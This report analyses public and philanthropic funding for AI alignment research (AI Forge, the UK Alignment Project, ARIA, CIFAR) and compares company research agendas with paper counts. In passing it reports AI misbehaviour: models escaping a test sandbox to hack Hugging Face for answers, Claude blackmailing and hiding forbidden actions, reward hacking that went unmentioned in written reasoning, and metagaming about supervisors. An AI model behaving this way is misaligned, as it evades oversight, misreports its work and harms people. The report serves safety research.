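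Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the forum. It issues the calls, passes the abstracts to the governing council and negotiates subcontracts with the winners. The council decides who can pitch and who gets funded. A diagram in *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a talk by Matthew Marge, the DARPA programme manager in charge, shows the companies on a scientific advisory board, with a separate board for national security. It also lists model credits and computing, which the companies presumably contribute, and intellectual property, early software and a "talent pool", which they presumably receive.

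GovSignals' *AI Forge* lists the first cycle as closed. In late August 2026, the forum's website showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. No list of winners appears to be public, so it is not yet clear what, if anything, the first cycle has funded.

GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists the second cycle's nine challenges, but the cycle's timetable is unclear. In late November the page still said that the next schedule "will be published on October 23rd". An outdated web page is weak evidence that the programme, which is supposed to move at the speed of the AI industry, is running late.

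The same page gives CAISI a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Concerns about the centre's independence in November 2026 have limited bearing on AI Forge, because DARPA and NSF lead the council that picks the projects. They matter more for the list of challenges, which the centre helps draw up.

### Would companies do this work anyway?

DARPA argues that public money is needed because these problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", so companies underfund them. Marge said more bluntly in August, "The market will not solve this organically". The report gives no figures on what companies spend to support the claim.

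Some of the challenges fit the claim well. Military systems have to work with old equipment and pass strict certification. One robustness challenge concerns systems that keep learning in the field while an enemy feeds them false data. Few commercial customers need such systems, which are meant for situations where periodic retraining would be too slow.

Other challenges fit it badly. Every company that trains on internet text is exposed to data poisoning, and every company that sells agents wants to know why those agents fail after hours of work. Another of the 15 challenges was showing that AI-generated science is correct, and companies have an obvious interest in that because they sell their models to scientists.

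*Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by Aaron Dorshow, a policy analyst at the advocacy group ARI, makes a stronger version of DARPA's argument, in which companies can see the payoff but competition pushes them to spend on more capable models first. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. Dorshow treats the hack as a sign that research on reliability is falling behind.

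The incident is a sign that OpenAI had not solved the problem, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had neglected it. Dorshow's article also attributes slow progress to the exceptional difficulty of the research, and a company could spend heavily on a hard problem and still fail. The incident also gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to prevent another. To show underinvestment, one would need to know how much companies spend on such work and what more money would achieve, and nobody outside the companies has good figures for either.

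The companies' part in choosing the challenges makes the claim harder to assess. It made sense to ask their staff, who know better than anyone what the companies are leaving undone. But a company also has a reason to nominate problems it would like someone else to pay for, and because the list was made by consensus, a topic that several companies disliked was unlikely to survive. The more than fifteen government AI officers who took part had needs of their own to press, which must have limited the companies' influence, but outsiders can't tell how much without a record of who proposed what.

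DARPA's pitch to the companies gives some grounds for suspicion. DARPA offers them more credibility in national security, access to top university talent and the chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Those are commercial benefits, even if not immediate ones. The verification offer deserves the most scrutiny, because companies that sell AI to the government would help decide how the government checks it.

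The agencies describe the research as pre-competitive, meaning that it comes before companies compete over products. NSF's *AI Forge* presents this as the principle behind the programme's design, and DARPA hypothesises that shared early research will help both industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. A company may badly want a reliable test for poisoned models but still not pay to develop one if its rivals would also benefit. On this view, it makes sense for companies to help choose the problems because they all share them.

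This is a better argument than the one about payoff, and the licensing terms are consistent with it. Teams should release their results under Apache 2.0 or a similarly permissive licence, so a start-up or another university could use them as freely as the eight companies. The argument justifies public money on the grounds that no single company can keep the benefits to itself, but it does not explain why some of the world's richest companies could not pool their own money to fund the research. They may be doing so in part by contributing model credits and computing, but the programme has not published how much.

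The 12-month limit is also in some tension with the agencies' repeated use of the word "foundational". A year is long enough to turn a promising method into a demonstration for the governing council, but it is a short time to establish a causal science of how models work. If most of the winning projects turn out to be demonstrations, they will be closer to what companies could have done for themselves.

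## Public funders outside the United States

In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project, a fund that supports alignment research almost exclusively, unlike NSF's safety programme. Its money comes from government, foundations and AI companies, and researchers in any country can apply.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions, and applicants had to address one of them. The first, the problem of AI control, is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security even when they attempt to. The second is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions, for example by changing training so that a model doesn't attempt blackmail.

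### An agenda for mathematicians and economists

AISI organised its agenda by academic discipline, so that an economist or a cryptographer could go straight to the questions relevant to their field. It invited work from complexity theory, game theory, learning theory, information theory and cognitive science, as well as more familiar kinds of machine learning. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says that staff deliberately chose areas they thought the AI safety community underrated.

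Some of these fields are more relevant to alignment than they sound. Complexity theorists study what a checker with little computing power can verify about the claims of a much more powerful one. A person supervising an AI smarter than they are is in roughly the weaker checker's position. Economists design rules for people who know more than the rule-maker and have their own aims. One question on the agenda is how well such rules would work if an AI could take actions its designers hadn't known about. Learning theorists try to predict what a system will learn from given data. A good theory of this kind might have helped Anthropic predict that safety training on ordinary chat would not carry over to Claude's use of software tools.

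In statements published by UK AISI, two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, particularly favour approaches that seek provable guarantees. NSF showed a similar preference in its 2023 call.

### Sixty projects in eight countries

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if AISI itself funded them.

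The fund's rules are looser than AI Forge's. It has no nationality restriction, and a university can submit as many distinct proposals as it likes. Companies can apply too, although the fund may offer them investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant. Like AI Forge, the fund is awkward for doctoral students. They can work on a project but usually can't lead one, and the fund covers their costs only while the project lasts.

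It was also meant to be fast. Applications opened on July 30 and closed on September 10, and AISI planned to announce decisions by November 19. The public announcement came on February 20, 2026, three months after the planned date but less than seven months after the call, compared with about ten months on NSF's standard timetable.

The table sorts ten of the projects by area, using descriptions from AISI and the recipients' institutions. The ten are not a random sample, because AISI chose three of them to show the range of its portfolio, and a separate funder within the coalition supports the four at Toronto and Alberta.

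| Project | Lead institution | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Design of safer systems |
| Rules and incentives for AI systems | Yale, MIT | Economics |
| Guarantees for groups of AI agents | Toronto | Game theory |
| More predictable training | Stanford | Physics and learning theory |
| Mathematical model of misalignment | Stanford | Learning theory |
| Simulated physics data for studying how AI learns | Toronto | Physics and learning theory |
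| Data needed to capture honest human preferences | Stanford | Preference learning |
| Corrective training against resistant behaviour | Alberta | Statistics, post-training |
| Estimating very rare failures | Alberta | Statistics, evaluation |
| Models that know they are being tested | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Evaluation, interpretability |

Eight of the ten projects rely mainly on mathematics, statistics, physics or economics. None is about a robot or a vehicle, unlike most projects in NSF's safety programme. If the other fifty are similar, the British fund has funded a lot of theory about the kind of system that frontier companies build.

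LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system it calls Scientist AI. One part records where web text came from and how trustworthy it is, so that a model can learn that somebody said something without learning that it is true or worth imitating. Another part proposes hypotheses, and a checker, trained to have as few goals of its own as possible, examines them. These two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic suspected that Claude's blackmailing came from internet stories about AI, and LawZero's tracking of sources is aimed at much the same problem. But the tracking would have to be built into a model's training from an early stage, and a grant of £1 million is far too small to try that at the scale of a frontier model.

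The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules around AI systems. Part of their project concerns memory. A company can make an AI forget last week's audit, which it can't do with an employee. An AI that doesn't remember previous tests has less chance to work out what its supervisors look for, but it may also be less useful. They aim to describe such trade-offs precisely enough for developers and policymakers to use. AISI had good reason to want them, because the question on its agenda about unexpected actions drew on a paper they wrote in 2005.

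Three research leaders at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen (2026) have two years of funding for five full-time researchers to study whether models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The team plans to deliberately train models to have this fault, find signs of it in their internal workings, and release the tools as open source. AISI has a direct interest in the answer because a good result on one of its own tests means much less if the model detected the test.

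Other projects are further from any use. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Different sets of parameters may fit the training data equally well, and it is hard to predict which set training will produce. Their optimiser is designed to follow a known probability distribution, which would make its behaviour easier to predict. They will then have to find out whether they can use this to steer training away from misaligned solutions, and the case for calling the project alignment research depends on that step. John Duchi, also at Stanford, leads a project on what data an AI agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* gives the project's title as "(Mis)aligned Preferences".

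Some results are already out. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, posted in September 2026, acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on text and its post-training. The paper cites *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published four months earlier, so at least one group in the programme is keeping up with company research.

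### Was the £27 million awarded, or only available?

The fund began with £15 million. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described more than £27 million as "now available", but by August the fund's homepage, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, described the same sum as the amount awarded to over 60 projects in the first round.

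The August version is probably right. Dividing £27 million by 60 gives an average of £450,000 a project, well within the range for grants, and OpenAI described its contribution as a way to fund more of the proposals experts had already vetted. "Available" may have been the natural word in February, when ministers were promising a second round that summer.

That round did not open. According to the homepage, AISI is now "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. The homepage gives no reason, but the first round may have used up the money.

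Even if AISI awarded all £27 million, researchers have not received that much in cash, because AISI normally pays monthly in arrears and much of the money for two-year projects is still to come. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) also reported that Amazon Web Services offered £5 million in cloud computing credits at the launch. It is unclear whether the £27 million includes these credits. If it does, the cash comes to about £22 million at most.

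The programme is large by either measure. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, £27 million is about $36 million, compared with the $20 million NSF planned to spend over both years of its safety programme. But NSF's grants last up to four years, while a British team that started in early 2026 will have finished by about early 2028 and doesn't know whether similar funding will be available then.

### Company money in a government fund

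OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. Anthropic and Amazon were partners from the start, and Anthropic was to supply computing, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Microsoft joined along with OpenAI, but the announcement did not say how much it was giving. OpenAI's money and Amazon's credits are together worth £10.6 million. The announcements don't say how much of the rest came from taxpayers, so calling this a £27 million public programme overstates the government's part.

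The funding is only partly pooled. Applicants fill in one form, which saves them from writing a separate proposal for each funder, but different funders can then pay for different projects. Canada's contribution goes to researchers in Canada, the British science ministry funds the team in Tübingen, and only certain funders accept companies. The arrangement also let OpenAI support work in mathematics and economics without setting up its own panel to judge it.

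At the launch, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, argued that governments, companies, philanthropists and researchers would have to work together to close the gaps in alignment research, Elizabeth Greenberg reported for the technology news site DIGIT. He is right that one government would struggle to cover so many fields alone, but that doesn't require funding from companies whose models the institute tests.

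#### Who chooses

AISI's researchers judged the short initial applications on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. Each shortlisted applicant then spent a few weeks improving the proposal with one of these researchers, called a research sponsor. Sponsors could not sit on the panel that assessed the final version, and a selection board made the decisions.

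UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence the selection process. The timing supports this, because experts had already reviewed the proposals when OpenAI announced the money. Anthropic and Amazon joined the coalition before applications closed, so the rules would have allowed them to score proposals. There seems to be no public account of whether they did.

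The advisory board has close ties to the people it advises on funding. Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Bengio, another adviser, founded LawZero, which won an award. These ties don't show that anyone behaved improperly. The advisers guide the direction of the research rather than select award winners, and AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. Knowledgeable advisers without such ties would be hard to find in a field this small, which is a good reason to publish who stepped aside from which decisions.

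#### What the companies get

OpenAI's stated reason is that its own researchers are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but that companies have no advantage in many other kinds of research. It also wants people outside the companies to be working on different methods in case today's main ones stop working on more capable systems. This reasoning is quite convincing, and it fits the projects that the fund chose.

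The companies also benefit in more self-interested ways. They get goodwill from a government that tests their models, and Amazon's credits have to be spent on Amazon's computers. Researchers own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence that it could in principle pass on to the companies, among others.

These sums are small for AI companies. DIGIT called £27 million a rounding error compared with the trillions going into AI development, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant is less than a thousandth of one percent of that valuation. The comparison is a little unfair, because a valuation is not a budget. Comparing the grant with OpenAI's spending on its own alignment research would be more useful, but OpenAI hasn't published that figure.

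Companies have other ways to fund outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped set up an AI Safety Fund, which awarded just over $5 million to 11 recipients chosen from more than 100 proposals. Many of the projects in the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or other large-scale harm, which companies need to know before they release a model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own training service. The Alignment Project looks much more like ordinary science funding than these programs do, and companies acting alone seem unlikely to have funded Bergemann and Morris.

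#### The worry about independence

AISI tests the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both back the fund. A company can gain influence over an institute by giving it money, even if the company doesn't choose any of the projects. Officials might play down a damaging test result, or avoid funding research that criticizes a backer's methods, without anyone asking them to.

There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the grant money is probably a smaller problem than UK AISI's reliance on companies for early access to their models. The institute advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits. It has also expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind, which is not listed as a backer of the fund. It could run grants without OpenAI's £5.6 million, but testing models would be much harder without access before release.

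### Britain's other programmes

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Britain modelled partly on DARPA, announced £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, more than twice the funding of the Alignment Project.

The original idea was to get useful work out of a powerful AI without having to trust it. Suppose the AI is to run a power grid. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must never happen, such as a blackout at a hospital. The AI proposes a plan and a proof that, in the model, the plan meets the specification. A much simpler program then checks the proof. People have to trust the checker, the specification and the model of the grid, but not the AI. The model is the weak point, because if the engineers left out storms, a valid proof doesn't show that the plan will meet the specification during one.

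ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the teams as experts in category theory (a branch of mathematics that helps combine different kinds of model), formal verification and the integration of AI into society. Their work is much closer to NSF's safety programme than to any of Anthropic's work on blackmail, and it shares that programme's difficulty with systems that output text.

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI under the heading "Mathematics for Safe AI" but now places it under "Trust Everything, Everywhere", alongside a newer programme called Scaling Trust. ARIA also offers smaller grants in the same area through *Opportunity seeds*, whose keywords include alignment and the formal verification of software. Software is a sensible target because it is easier to specify what a program should do than what could go wrong with a power grid. However, the new heading is only weak evidence of how ARIA has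 spent its money.

AISI also has smaller schemes, which mostly fund work other than alignment. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting society from the effects of AI, in subjects such as court decisions, telecoms networks and wearable cameras. Perhaps five concern how AI agents behave or make choices. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the Challenge Fund pays £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as misuse and attacks on safeguards. Counting all of AISI's grants would therefore overstate its spending on alignment.

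### Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific

Canada takes part in the Alignment Project through CIFAR, a research charity funded by the Canadian, Alberta and Québec governments and private donors. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR committed C$1 million and chose four projects, each with C$165,000 for one year and a possible second year. Funding all four would cost C$660,000 for one year and C$1.32 million for two, so the commitment may not cover a second year for every project.

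The project on rare failures, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, is an example of what such a small grant might achieve. A model that misbehaves once in ten million conversations will usually pass a test of ten thousand, but over a billion conversations it would misbehave about a hundred times. Statisticians have long had tools for estimating the odds of events too rare to observe directly. Jiang wants to apply these tools to language models, which would let regulators compare two models that both pass every ordinary test.

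With these four projects, the research programme that CIFAR runs for the Canadian AI Safety Institute has sixteen. The rest of the programme is broader and includes networks on AI-generated evidence in court and on linguistic inequality, so not all sixteen projects are alignment research.

The European Union pays for AI research mainly through its Horizon Europe programme, which includes the European Research Council. The EU usually uses the label "trustworthy AI", which covers privacy and fairness as well as alignment, so an EU alignment total would require the same difficult choices about what to count as an NSF total. No EU body is listed as a backer of the Alignment Project, but the Tübingen grant means that some alignment research in the EU depends on funding from the British government and its partners.

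Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the coalition in February 2026, but the announcements don't include a figure for its contribution. Singapore, Japan and South Korea also have AI safety institutes, but they are not listed as members. Singapore's institute grew out of a S$50 million centre for digital trust at Nanyang Technological University. The centre also covers subjects such as privacy technology, so the S$50 million can't be treated as an alignment budget. The Japanese and South Korean institutes are known more for testing and standards than for grants to universities. China is also outside the coalition and supports university AI research through its national science foundation and science ministry. There is no agreed figure for alignment grants in any of these countries.

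### How the sums compare

Foundations spend on a similar scale to these governments. Transformer, which discloses that it gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, counted about $12 million in grants from that foundation for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. That figure is out of date, because in early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research, expecting to spend about $40 million.

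Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* includes 47 projects, on questions such as whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced about $10 million for a first group of 27 projects. Like DARPA, it argues that companies have weak incentives to fund safety research that is years from a product.

A single paper may draw on several of these sources. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) came from a group that Coefficient Giving supports, used a British government supercomputer through AISI, and ran partly on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

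The amounts in the table below can't be added together because some of the funding overlaps. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA also back the Alignment Project, CIFAR's grants are part of that project, and NSF's figure includes money from Open Philanthropy. Where a funder has not announced a yearly budget, the table gives the total for a funding round or a whole programme.

| Funder and programme | Sum | Topic | Grant size | Duration |
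|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and partners, Alignment Project | £27 million, one round | Alignment and AI control | £50,000 to £1 million | 6 to 24 months |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million, whole programme | Mathematical guarantees | Varies | Varies |
| UK AISI, Systemic Safety | Up to £4 million, one round | Effects of AI on society | Up to £200,000 | About 12 months |
| CIFAR, Alignment Project grants | C$1 million, one round | Theory and statistics of alignment | C$165,000 a year | One year, perhaps two |
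| NSF, safety programme | $10 million a year, 2023 and 2024 | Mostly robots and controllers | Up to $800,000 or $1.5 million | Up to three or four years |
| DARPA and NSF, AI Forge | No total announced | Interpretability, control, robustness | Up to $1.5 million | 12 months |
| Philanthropy: Coefficient Giving | About $12 million in 2024 | Technical alignment and oversight | Varies | Varies |
| Philanthropy: Schmidt Sciences | About $10 million, first group | Evaluation, reasoning, groups of agents | About $370,000 on average | Varies |

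## How company topics differ: agendas and counts of papers

A university team usually chooses a question and then looks for a system to study it on. A frontier company in 2026 normally studies its own latest model, and many of its questions come from things that model did wrong. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the web page of its alignment team, divides the team's work into training Claude to behave well and checking whether it does. In October 2026 the team published a report on unintended actions by Claude, some of which happened during Anthropic's internal use of the model.

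### What the companies work on now

The research on blackmail belongs to the training half. Kutasov and colleagues studied both what caused the behavior and what sort of training carries over to situations nobody planned for. They worked mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The conversations about ethical dilemmas worked so well largely because of how Claude wrote them. In the last of several steps, Claude reviewed each conversation alongside part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and rewrote the answer to fit. A model trained on the finished conversations misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the rewriting.

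Researchers tested whether the model was imitating AIs in fiction by changing the AI's name in a scenario. It misbehaved more often under names other than Claude. They then trained it on documents about Claude's constitution and on invented stories in which AIs behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

These rates come from Anthropic's own tests, and the same research gives good reason to be careful with them. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail there. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

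OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. In October 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. The Model Spec is a statement of aims, so it has no experimental result to compare with Anthropic's.

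Checking a model's behaviour has become harder. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and companies have other models read it for signs of misbehaviour. This works only as long as a model writes down what it is really doing.

In a small Google training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words to do with hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

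In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty had therefore taught it to stop mentioning hacks but not to stop using them. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains the policy. The exact figures may not hold for a full-sized model, but the comparison makes it fairly clear that the penalty caused the change.

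OpenAI has reported a related change, an increase in what its researchers call metagaming. A metagaming model looks beyond the scenario it has been given and reasons about how someone will score or supervise it. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI doesn't think metagaming is harmful in itself, but a model would have to do it before it could evade its overseers. Later in training, the model may also stop writing this reasoning down.

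If written reasoning becomes less reliable, researchers can look inside the model instead. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term project to break models down into components that people can understand. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is the need to find out why Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

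Google DeepMind's team had made much the same change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly, with regular experiments to measure progress. The team would like more university researchers to do the same.

Much company safety research is about misuse, a different problem from alignment. Pages 21 to 54 of Google's report cover whether people could use Gemini 4 Argon for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, and another eight pages cover safeguards. The alignment assessment starts on page 90.

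Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows how fast such work can go. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for finding ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic finished in October, less than eight months later and sooner than NSF would normally have made an award. Cheng points out that the roadmap currently has no goal for alignment. Since Anthropic does alignment research, the most likely explanation is that results there are hard to promise by a given date.

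### Counting papers from five companies and six universities

Agendas cover recent work that companies have chosen to describe. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). A keyword search followed by a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and a model then sorted each into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. Most of the figures split the credit for joint papers, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

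Companies concentrated their research on alignment and testing, and their output in both had accelerated. Universities had come to do almost all the research on ethics and bias, which includes work on models that treat people differently because of their race or income without good reason. Companies published little on policy or on what happens after a model's release, and hardly anything on the safety of agents. Google DeepMind also worked on privacy and security, which Strauss and colleagues connect with its interest in selling secure cloud services.

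Safety made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers, about a sixth (255 of 1,527), than of the universities', about an eighth (438 of 3,578).

The companies and universities differ much more in how often their papers are cited. The companies published fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the universities, but those papers had about 120,000 citations, against 79,000 for the universities. Company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers, and OpenAI's averaged 278. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Even after allowing for choice of topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%.

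Citations measure attention, and a paper about how a famous chatbot works will get plenty of it even if the ideas came from elsewhere. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that universities often establish the basic concepts that companies later refine. The totals also depend heavily on a few papers. The dataset has no citations for OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters. So the study probably understates the companies' lead in citations, but that lead is a poor measure of how much useful research each side did.

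### Medicine, misinformation and other high-stakes uses

Strauss and colleagues worry most about the lack of research on AI in everyday use. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and a few similar subjects. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. They counted 8 company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation. Six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with how models influence people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.

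Those are percentages of all the generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety. A keyword match also doesn't show that a paper is about a risk. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones counted as safety research, and some of the others may just have presented a better model for banks or hospitals. So the share of papers on high-stakes risks is probably lower than 4% or 6%, unless the keywords missed a great many.

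The gap between companies and universities varies by subject too. On accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, the companies published almost as many papers as the universities (24 against 28) from a much smaller total. Without accuracy, the shares are roughly 3% for companies and 5% for universities. This fits the idea that companies study the faults that cost them money, since customers are more likely to complain when a chatbot makes things up than when it flatters them.

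The study may understate the companies' work because it leaves out the system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with new models. Companies often report tests for dangerous abilities in such documents. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, has 15 pages on harmful manipulation. Strauss and colleagues object that companies acknowledge the risk of persuasion in system cards without describing matching safeguards.

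Some company research on everyday use has also appeared since the count ended. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* lists a 2026 study of what nearly 81,000 Claude users want and fear from AI, and a dataset to help outsiders study how people use Claude. Strauss and colleagues want independent researchers to have routine access to records from deployed systems.

### Six universities are not public science

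The choice of universities is the count's biggest weakness for comparing companies with public funders. Only two of the twenty projects in NSF's safety programme involve any of the six universities, and both pair UC Berkeley with another university. The search terms cover language models and related systems, so they would have missed much of the programme's robotics work even if more universities had been included. The count leaves out Im and Li's papers because Wisconsin isn't on the list, and the Alignment Project had not yet opened. Some work from the six universities is not publicly funded. These well-known universities may also be better connected to the companies than most holders of public grants are.

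The categories are also less reliable than they look. Strauss and colleagues name three different OpenAI models in different places as the one that sorted the papers, which would make the work hard to repeat. Their definition of research on post-deployment risks specifically includes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user too much. Yet several papers on sycophancy and persuasion, some of them well cited, ended up under alignment or elsewhere. Some of the apparent neglect of post-deployment risks therefore comes from allowing each paper only one category.

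Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that publication declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. A subject that looks neglected may therefore be one that a company still studies but no longer publishes on.

### An earlier count, and what happened next

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to allow for unpublished work by considering what companies had reason to study. They first sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches, by hand, with a language model as a check. Improving human feedback, which includes RLHF, made up 39% of the papers. Interpretability made up 24%, robustness 13% and safety evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, 11%. The other five approaches had 11 papers between them. They found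 no papers on AI control or on safety in groups of interacting AI systems.

They then considered whether each approach would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. RLHF does well by this standard, because it makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend anyone. Three approaches had few or no papers and seemed unlikely to become much more attractive to companies:

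- Model organisms, which are simple demonstrations of deception or other bad behaviour in a model, made so that researchers can test remedies on them.
- Multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks when AI systems interact.
- Safety by design, for example systems with formal proofs that they will behave in certain ways.

Delaney and colleagues thought these might progress slowly without help from governments, philanthropists or universities. Public money has since gone to all three. NSF and ARIA have paid for a lot of work on proofs, one of CIFAR's grants is for guarantees about groups of agents, and the team in Tübingen plans to train models that behave differently when they detect a test. NSF's call came out more than a year before Delaney and colleagues' advice, so this funding isn't evidence that funders took it.

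The expectation about companies has held up less well, at least for model organisms. Kutasov and colleagues mention earlier work at Anthropic on auditing them, and borrowed a training method from it. Companies' work on control has changed even more. The count included no papers on it, although Delaney and colleagues did not put it among the three approaches with weak incentives. By October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon report had a section on it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a June 2026 framework for testing defences against scheming models, such as those that deliberately do poor work on alignment research. Companies now use their models as agents, sometimes for alignment research, so they have much more reason to care about control than they did in 2024.

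The count of 80 is therefore best read as a record of past research. It also covers only papers, so a long post such as *Teaching Claude Why* would probably not have been included.

### AI safety and AI ethics as separate literatures

A newer count, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compares papers by subject instead of by employer. It covers 1,775 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics and 1,780 papers on AI safety, up to July 2025. The split between the two fields matters here because universities most clearly outweigh companies on ethics and bias, and because public institutes such as TRAILS fund that subject.

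A language model scored how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. On these scores, 95.4% of papers fell into a group that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call disengaged. Only 59 papers seriously tried to bring the fields together, and 32 mainly attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do the latter.

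The 95.4% figure sounds worse than it is, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring also counts papers that just stick to their subject. A paper on bias in hiring software, for example, has no particular need to discuss loss of control. When the researchers checked a sample, their scores also differed from the model's quite often. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own answers, so the later figures are a generous measure of agreement.

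In their comparison of topics, participation by affected people, effects on workers and ways to challenge an automated decision appear almost only in the ethics papers. The safety papers contain most of the work on reverse-engineering models and all of the work on monitoring their written reasoning. Both fields study human values and how to build them into a system. Of the 59 papers that bring the fields together, about a quarter deal with reward models or similar methods, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 deals with robustness, which a fifth of the disengaged papers cover.

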